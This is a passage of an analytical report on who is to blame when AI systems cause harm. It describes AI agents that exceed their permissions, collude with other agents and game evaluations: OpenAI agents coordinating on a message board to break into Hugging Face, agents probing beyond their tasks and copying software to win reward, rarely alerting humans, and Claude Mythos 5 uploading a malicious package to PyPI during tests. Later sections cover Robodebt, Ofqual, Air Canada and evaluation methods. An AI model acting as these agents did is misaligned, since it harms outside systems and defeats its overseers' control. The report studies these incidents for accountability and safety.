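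Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased internal model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

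OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that the model was part of the cause. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a high reward. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that reinforcing such behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

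The behaviour had also appeared in tasks that weren't cybersecurity tests. In early May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the online files it needed, so it tried to get around the restriction. A few days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing protein file. These cases make it hard to blame the July attack on ExploitGym alone.

But both of those tasks were also broken, and unsolvable tasks are the best-documented factor in the setting. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one an OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer.

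An unsolved task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it divided them evenly among the tasks, at least 4,000 worked on unsolved ones. Most of those agents never used the board, though some may have run out of time before they found it.

OpenAI also compared setups. During the July tests, the agents ran without the safeguards and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for customers. In a later experiment, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests fell by a factor of more than 100 under the production setup. This is good evidence that the setup mattered but, like the fall from 10 to 0.1 in the invented example, it doesn't reduce the model's part to 1 per cent.

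Another difference was that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the July evaluations, although it already used this software to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Warnings and the decision to continue

Whether an alert would have prevented the attack depends on how staff responded. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. On 27 June, according to Axios, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the board. They decided that the evaluation could continue. (The *New Indian Express* column was therefore wrong to say that staff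 noticed only when the agents crashed the server in July.)

Chockler and Halpern's measure can clarify the problem. Suppose that preventing the attack required both an alert and a decision to stop the tests, and that staff in July would have let the tests continue, as they did in June. Then neither turning on the monitors nor having a more cautious team would have prevented the attack alone. Each factor becomes decisive only after the other changes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If staff would instead have stopped the tests after an alert in July, the missing monitors have a degree of 1. The agents' tendency to stray from their tasks has a degree of 1 in both cases, provided that the attack would not have happened without it.

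Sorting the main factors by Ezell and colleagues' categories brings out a gap in the framework.

| Factor | Category |
|---|---|
| Training that rewarded some out-of-bounds behaviour | System |
| Test setup without the production instructions | System |
| Tasks that no model had solved | Contextual |
| A server that supposedly separate agents shared | Contextual |
| A published description of stricter scoring than OpenAI used | Contextual |
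| Wrong conclusions about how OpenAI would score the answers | Cognitive error |
| Continuing after recognizing that the attack was outside the task | Cognitive error |
| Warnings that did not reach the right people | No clear category |
| The decision on 27 June to continue | No clear category |

Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme that has levels for supervision and organizational influences, but their own three categories have no obvious equivalent. An investigator who relied on those categories could explain the agents' behaviour well and still miss why nobody stopped it.

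### Mistakes about the scoring

The entries about scoring come from the outside investigation. Within hours of setting up the board, agents found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

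Wijk and colleagues think the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer. Another common motive, seen in 89, was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system sorted the motives and the investigators didn't check its work in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions in its account, though it also describes the confusion over scoring.

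The agents' main motive matters for prevention. If they mainly wanted solutions, removing the unsolvable tasks would address much of the motive. If they were mainly worried about the scorer, an accurate description of it might have ended the attack sooner, but only because they could have cheated without attacking.

### Agents that declined to join

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. The investigators found only a few cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

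A few agents did decline. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and another that recognized it as hacking and decided against it. Wijk and colleagues describe one that avoided the attack entirely. In another case, an agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

In these cases, agents found the board but stayed out of the attack. If they ran on the same model as the agents that joined, small differences in what they read or when they arrived may have affected whether an agent joined. But refusals were too rare to protect Hugging Face.

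### How the model and the setting shaped each other

It would be hard to separate the model from its setting even with a well-designed experiment, because each had already changed the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the internal model trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. The model may have learned to look for such opportunities because weak controls made them available. OpenAI also says that technical faults and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended. Training a model on tasks that have no proper solution encourages reward hacking.

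In July, the agents changed their own setting. One agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the main board, and more than 50 others were using the board within a few hours. Later agents therefore worked in a different setting from earlier ones, although OpenAI hadn't changed the tests, and the 700 agents that joined the attack did not fail independently of one another.

For the same reason, making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure would not necessarily make a similar incident a hundred times less likely. With far fewer agents willing to take part, the group might never have formed. But one agent might also have been enough to start it.

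OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is too generous. OpenAI lists impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and, as Hitchcock and Knobe would predict, presents these conditions as abnormal. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected some tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, they estimated that 30 to 40 per cent could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The combination may have surprised the company, but it had good reason to expect at least two of the conditions.

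### Comparisons that OpenAI chose

OpenAI published evidence against both its model and its precautions, which makes its account more credible than if it had blamed only the model. But OpenAI chose most of the comparisons, and the important ones are incomplete.

The hundredfold result is the clearest example. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can drop" by that much, so other tests may have shown smaller reductions. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested. The model's identity matters because OpenAI told the outside investigators that its own researchers no longer had access to the internal model. The experiment also changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so the result doesn't show which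 change helped.

There is no equally direct comparison of models in the same setting. The 95 and 5 per cent figures cover only the agents that took part. To compare the two models' tendencies, one would also need to know how many agents OpenAI launched with each model and how long it let them run. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that the problem wasn't confined to one experimental model, but both models came from the same developer.

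The training evidence has a similar weakness. Misbehaviour became more common while training was rewarding it, as one would expect if the rewards were a cause. Repeating the training without those rewards would be a stronger test. The claim about monitoring concerns a system that OpenAI improved after studying the incident, so it doesn't show what the monitors available in early July would have caught.

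Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the origins of the behaviour in training or the effectiveness of safeguards, because both were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI did ask them to consider whether ExploitGym had contributed. The independent evidence is therefore stronger on the tasks than on the training or the monitoring, but this does not show which mattered most. Limits on scope are one reason for calls for compulsory inquiries.

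A fuller test may still be possible, because OpenAI has kept saved versions of the internal model in restricted storage. Researchers could compare a version from before the suspect training with a later one, under both the July setup and the production setup, on solvable and unsolvable tasks. They could run all eight conditions in a sealed environment with simulated outside services. If the earlier version rarely strayed even on unsolvable tasks under the July setup, the evidence that the later training caused the straying would be much stronger. If both versions strayed equally often, the rewards that OpenAI found would matter less than the tasks and the setup.

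## When blaming the algorithm or the setup shifts responsibility

OpenAI investigated its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and most organizations that explain an AI incident have a similar stake in the conclusion. Critics accuse them of shifting responsibility either by blaming the algorithm, which makes a decision by managers look like a malfunction, or by blaming a user, employee or contractor, which protects the product.

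The first charge, that blaming the algorithm shifts responsibility, is older than modern AI. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about the computer as a scapegoat in 1994. Software is convenient to blame because it can't be fired or give its own account, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. But the charge is only fair if the algorithm was not at fault, and official findings on three well-known cases differ on whether it was.

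### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject.

For A levels, the exams that largely decide university places, Ofqual's model calculated how many of each grade a school should get. It started from the school's recent results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the grades to students in rank order. In large classes the teachers' own grades had no effect, so an outstanding student at a school with no recent top grades would probably not get one. Teachers' grades, which tended to be generous,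 did count in small classes, and private schools had more of these.

The model lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted and raised about 2 per cent. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper named after a slogan from the student protests, reports that state-school students tended to lose grades while private-school students were more likely to gain them. Since gains were rare everywhere, private-school students were better off mainly because they lost less.

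Ministers abandoned the grades within days. Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The software had met its specification by keeping the national spread of grades fairly close to earlier years, as Williamson had asked, but the word "mutant" suggests that it had turned into something its makers did not intend.

The model did much worse by the standard of what a student could reasonably expect. When Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results, it gave students their actual grade at most about two-thirds of the time, depending on the subject. Even that test overstated the model's accuracy, because it ranked students by their real exam marks instead of their teachers' judgement. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the episode in 2021, concluded that it would have been extremely hard for any model to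 win public confidence in those conditions. The decision to use a model was therefore at least as important as how Ofqual built it.

*Fuck the Algorithm* separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. One can say that the algorithm favoured private schools, because the rule for small classes was part of it, but one can also hold officials responsible, because they chose the rule. Johnson's phrase misled people because placing the bias in the algorithm seemed to settle who was responsible.

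### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the government could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count A$1,000 as income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and demand money back, although the person had correctly reported earning nothing.

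Robodebt's software could produce a false debt with correct arithmetic and no malfunction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that its method of averaging income did not fit the law. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

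The calculation was plainly a defective way to find overpayments, but the defect was in a rule that officials had chosen. A programmer who implemented it perfectly would have produced the same false debts. The scheme also made recipients find old payslips to disprove a debt, whereas staff had previously done more of the checking.

Robodebt is an imperfect example of blaming the algorithm, because ministers spent years defending the scheme. The focus on automation comes more from the scheme's popular nickname than from anything the government said.

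### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered what the airline owed a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

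Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase, which made the case famous, is the tribunal's wording, not the airline's. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

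This case has the clearest technical failure of the three, since the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy. The cause is unknown because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. A language model could have invented the answer, or it could have come from an out-of-date script written by an employee. The tribunal didn't need to know which, because the chatbot's error didn't excuse the airline in either case.

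### Experiments on blame

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of how people judge companies that discriminate against women in hiring. The participants, who included online volunteers, a roughly representative sample and technology workers, read that either a person or an algorithm had made the decisions. Those who read about an algorithm were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attributed the difference to people being less likely to think that an algorithm is motivated by prejudice.

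Liying Xu, Feng Yu and Kaiping Peng found a similar pattern in China. In six experiments reported in 2022, covering several kinds of discrimination, participants had less desire to punish an algorithm than a person. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to one country or to sexism in hiring. However, wanting to punish an algorithm differs from wanting to punish the company behind it, so the Chinese experiments support only part of the original finding.

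*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who judged an AI system, its developer and its user separately. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed the developer and the user more, but not the AI. So people don't simply shift blame from humans to machines. This is compatible with the result from Bigman and colleagues, because they compared an algorithm with a human decision-maker, while these studies compared worse and better conduct by an AI. Using an algorithm may give a company some protection from blame, but the company can still lose it if the algorithm's reasons turn out to be discriminatory.

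These experiments used short descriptions of events that had not affected the participants. But the students who protested in 2020 were outraged by an algorithm. The weaker reaction may also be reasonable, since a company that carelessly buys a biased tool has arguably done less wrong than a manager who despises women. The victims lose the same jobs either way, though, and the difference in motive is a poor reason to excuse the company from compensating them.

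### Blame as information

Killoran and Park (2026) take a more favourable view of people who blame an AI in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion essay that draws on earlier studies. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible, and that treating it as responsible lets designers and executives escape blame. But they think dismissing all such blame as scapegoating wastes information.

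They divide complaints into three types. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the organization explained the system badly. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that it took too much authority away from people. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that it crossed a moral boundary. An investigator could use such complaints to decide where to look first. If a hundred customers independently say that nobody could overrule a system, the problem is probably real.

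Complaints are weaker evidence of cause. People can be baffled by a system that works well, or trust one that is failing them without their noticing. Complaints also reflect what people have heard. When a prime minister talks about a "mutant algorithm", more people may blame the algorithm, and an investigator may then treat their complaints as evidence that it was at fault. Killoran and Park propose that future research link types of blame to legal outcomes, which would help test whether the types predict anything.

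### Who responds after an incident

For *From Incidents to Insights*, the Cambridge researchers Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had started to label official responses by the systems' developers and deployers, and had labelled 163 reports about only 48 incidents.

The researchers read these reports and judged that 97 per cent did not meet the database's definition of a response. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 at one point, but five in 163 fits the percentage.) Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or a company's replies to a journalist or regulator.

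Perhaps surprisingly, incidents were more likely to have a labelled response when nobody knew who had built or deployed the system. Such incidents made up 9 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. Most of the unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In one, students at a New Jersey high school shared fake nude pictures of girls, and parents, the school, police and politicians all reacted publicly.

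The indirect company remarks often shifted blame. After a report that *Sports Illustrated* had published articles by fake authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a hospital found that a sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The first spokesperson shifted blame to a supplier and the second to a customer, though either remark could be accurate.

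The figures are too small and uneven to show how often companies avoid responsibility. Editors had labelled responses only since 2023, and a few controversial cases account for many of the labels. A company may also have apologized privately to the person it harmed. The research better supports the modest claim that being easy to identify does not by itself make a company explain what happened. Even in the five volunteered statements, companies promised improvement but said little about what they had learned.

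### The moral crumple zone

The opposite criticism is that blaming people protects the technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

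One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had helped create the conditions for them by leaving the pilots little to do until something went wrong.

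The operator in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, may be a more recent example of a "crumple zone". Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and charged her the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The term fits her only partly because, although the software gave her almost no warning, she could have watched the road.

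Applying Elish's idea therefore requires separate evidence that the person had little control. Without it, the idea could be used to excuse anyone who works with a machine. A practical check is whether other competent people with the same training, information and time would have done much better. If they would not, replacing the person will not remove the danger.

Companies can also point to a human decision without accusing anyone of a mistake. Families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had wrongly cut off care that doctors had approved. Killoran and Park report the company's answer that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. That answer is good if reviewers often departed from the tool's estimate and had no reason to fear the consequences, and the company's records of their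 decisions should show whether this was so. The families' claim of a 90 per cent error rate also needs care, because it rests on denials that patients appealed. The lawsuit alleges that fewer than 1 per cent of patients appeal, and those who did may have had unusually strong cases.

### Breaches during Irregular's tests

A more difficult example of the reverse charge comes from Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into outside systems during tests that Irregular oversaw. In November Bloomberg reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure at his company. He said that staff had not set up the isolation as intended and that the models had not subverted any safeguards.

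The developers agree with him on the narrow question of how the models got out. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of data. OpenAI (2026) says its models were told there was no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it open. In one test, the fictional target shared a name with a real website. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* cites experts who thought some of the coverage was too dramatic, since the models' task was to find vulnerabilities. They added that monitoring could have caught the connection in time.

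The models' behavior once they were outside is a separate question. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model in a test). Anthropic said its models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

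A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. In September, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models believed, which it had based on their written reasoning. It now thought Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. To test this, researchers reran parts of the incident with changes.

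| Change | Result for Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence alone | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems; during the incident the model clearly did so in 1% of its actions |
| Adding signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the upload | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted about as often as before (45%) |
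| Stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
| Reminding it which systems were in scope | It stopped at once in 90% of reruns |
| Giving the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the July account. If a false belief fully explained the conduct, correcting the belief should have changed the conduct, but it mostly didn't until the correction became impossible to dispute. The last two rows partly support blaming the setup, because the original instructions didn't specify which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic used other AI models to grade many of these results, and it is more confident in the comparisons than in the exact rates.

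In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the model from that point, it kept attacking in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. OpenAI's description of its model as "mistaking" a real website for part of the test resembles the claim Anthropic withdrew and would need similar reruns to support it.

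### Motive and truth

Anthropic had an obvious motive to blame the setup in July, since a misconfigured test harms its reputation less than a reckless model does. That motive doesn't make the July account false. If a company would blame its contractor nine times in ten whether or not its own model had misbehaved, its statement is no evidence either way. An outsider would be as wrong to conclude from the statement that the model was at fault as to take the company's word.

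Admissions are usually more credible, because a company has less reason to make them when they are untrue. Anthropic's September assessment is an admission about its product, and Lahav's is about his firm. Neither goes entirely against its author's interests. Anthropic cites the difficulty of such problems as a reason to pace AI development, which it already supported. Lahav's clients make the models, and a mistake that he calls "very straightforward" to fix is less damaging to a testing company than doubt about whether anyone can test these models safely. He said Irregular solved it on "the same day where everything happened", but he can only mean the day of discovery, since Anthropic's earliest known breach dates from January and the company did not find any until July.

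The amount of detail outsiders can check is a better guide than motive to whether an explanation shifts responsibility. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can dispute Anthropic's reading of it. Irregular has released much less. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the company called the three incidents then known "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. According to Bloomberg, an 11,000-word post by Lahav that month did not explain what had gone wrong. To judge Irregular's explanation, outsiders would need to know which setting was wrong, who was supposed to check it, and how time pressure interfered.

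Tests without the configuration error already provide some evidence. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Its instructions identified the networks the models could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. OpenAI reports that the institute still found 19 events in which models exceeded the limits of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. These events happened without a misconfiguration, so a configuration error can't be necessary for this kind of conduct. The comparison is imperfect because the institute had not spelled out how the agents could use the internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause.

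Counting the uneventful runs would also help. If Irregular's error left the internet open in thousands of tests and models attacked real systems in only a handful, investigators should ask what was different about that handful, such as an unreachable target or an unlucky name. If most models with an open connection and a blocked task left the test environment, their behavior would look much less like a fluke of one bad setup.

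The best evidence often dates from before the incident, when nobody yet needed an excuse. Williamson's direction to Ofqual and the 2014 legal advice on income averaging are better evidence about those failures than anything ministers said afterwards. For the Irregular tests, the equivalent would be the agreed isolation requirements, any checks that staff skipped, and earlier signs of recklessness in the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview its employees about confidential matters and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could reveal some of this evidence on the developer's side.

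## Testing the model or testing the system in use

Tests run before release can also provide evidence gathered before anyone has a failure to excuse. Evaluators choose what to test based on where they expect failures to start. Someone who favours the model-defect explanation would measure a trait, such as how often a model invents facts, in every new version. Someone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that safety is not a property of the model would measure what happens when people use the system. At Kenwood, the first evaluator would have shown the gun detector thousands of pictures of harmless objects, while the second would have staged a false alarm, cancelled it, and watched whether anyone still called the police.

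The two evaluators also reason in opposite directions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that safety frameworks often start with something a model can do and then work out how it might cause harm. It proposes starting with the harm and working back to everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, a focus on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The example is a good reason to consider causes other than the levee, but it doesn't show that spending the money elsewhere would have saved more lives.

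### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed that evaluators test both the technology and its use. Their framework draws on Leveson's ideas about system safety and has three layers, which differ in what the evaluator examines.

The capability layer covers the AI system's technical parts, including its training data, its filters and the model's answers. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, including whether it works for them and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers the AI system's effects on larger systems, such as a hospital, the economy or the natural environment. The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and evaluators can work on all three at once.

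Evaluators could measure the risk of false medical advice at every layer. At the capability layer, they could give the model questions from medical exams and count the wrong answers. This would show how often the model is wrong, but not whether anyone would act on its mistakes.

Evaluators could test the interaction layer by describing a set of symptoms to volunteers, letting half of them consult the model, and comparing how many in each half choose the right level of care. Some volunteers might ignore a wrong answer or misunderstand a correct one.

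At the systemic layer, evaluators could compare emergency departments in areas with and without the chatbot, counting patients who came too late and those who didn't need to come. A very cautious chatbot could keep each user safe and still overwhelm hospitals by sending in every user with a headache.

### Coverage in 2023 and since

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6 per cent tested capabilities, 9.1 per cent tested human interaction and 5.3 per cent tested systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). An evaluation can involve people without testing human interaction. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that participants usually grade a model's answers, which measures the model and not its effect on a user.

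The percentages count methods without weighting them by how much each is used. A year-long hospital study counts the same as a benchmark that a developer runs every night, so capability tests may have dominated practice even more than the percentages show.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues extended the search to mid-December 2023 in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024). They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same imbalance, which they attributed partly to AI researchers' preference for familiar methods, particularly automated benchmarks. Companies also publish mainly capability results when they announce a model, and outsiders can easily send questions to a commercial model.

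More recent reviews give little sign that the balance has shifted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on pre-deployment work, such as alignment and testing, and the review found large gaps in research on areas such as healthcare and finance. It could not count unpublished company research.

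*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release. Developers reported little on social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. But the study deliberately excluded effects on people and society that depend on how someone uses a model, which the two outer layers cover. Neither review repeats the 2023 count, so they don't show how much its percentages have changed.

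Capability testing also has gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared the questions in a set of benchmarks with risks that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found 813 questions about misalignment, five about autonomy and none about evading human oversight. Groups such as METR and AISI have since tested agents for some of this behaviour.

### A randomized study of medical advice

The best evidence for testing how people use a model is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

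The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through one or two scenarios.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

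| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in participants' final answers (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Chance could explain some of the differences between models, but not the large fall from the first row to the second. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations. About 26 of the roughly 60 percentage points between the models' score and their users' score therefore arose because no relevant condition came up in the conversation. The other 34 or more arose because participants left a relevant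 condition that had come up out of their answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant left necessary information out of the first message, and only seven of these 16 added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

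Two tests without human users did not predict these failures. In the first, the models answered 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic where its users scored below 20 per cent. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from the human users.

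The study strongly supports testing with users, but it is weaker evidence that the setting caused the problem. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a model that also asked questions might have received more of the information it needed. Testing how people use a model can therefore reveal a defect in the model.

The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and a frightened person might try harder or think less clearly. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too. A developer that thinks users would do better could repeat the experiment with a newer model.

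### What model tests do better

A developer can run the same benchmark on every version of a model and see within hours whether a change in training made it worse. Outsiders can use the same benchmark to compare rival products. Field studies are harder to repeat because the users and the product keep changing. Benchmarks lose some of this advantage if a company updates its model without saying so. Developers can also test training data or a small early version of the model, at a stage when correcting a problem usually costs much less.

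Some harms are too serious to leave to field studies. A field study of whether a model helps amateurs build biological weapons could begin only after someone had tried to build one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could succeed with a model's help, so they measure something related, such as the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. They also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve between tests.

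Model tests also suit agents that act alone, because no user can leave out a symptom or misunderstand the answer. AISI caught agents cheating in its tests without waiting for a real break-in. The agent's tools and permissions in the test must still resemble those it will have in use.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead in the same way as medical exams, because an amateur may get much less out of a model than its exam score suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore also lists "human uplift trials", which measure how well people carry out a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help. Someone with months to practise may still get more out of the model than a volunteer does in an afternoon. These trials belong to the interaction layer, even though their purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous.

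*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls benchmarks an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, partly because they don't estimate how likely real-world hazards are. Some benchmarks also measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test for harmful stereotypes that included the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon". Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test, so Weidinger and colleagues want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret.

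These objections are weaker when a model does badly on a sound test. If it gets simple questions about drug doses wrong, its developer doesn't need a study with patients to know that it isn't ready to give medical advice.

### The cost of waiting for real use

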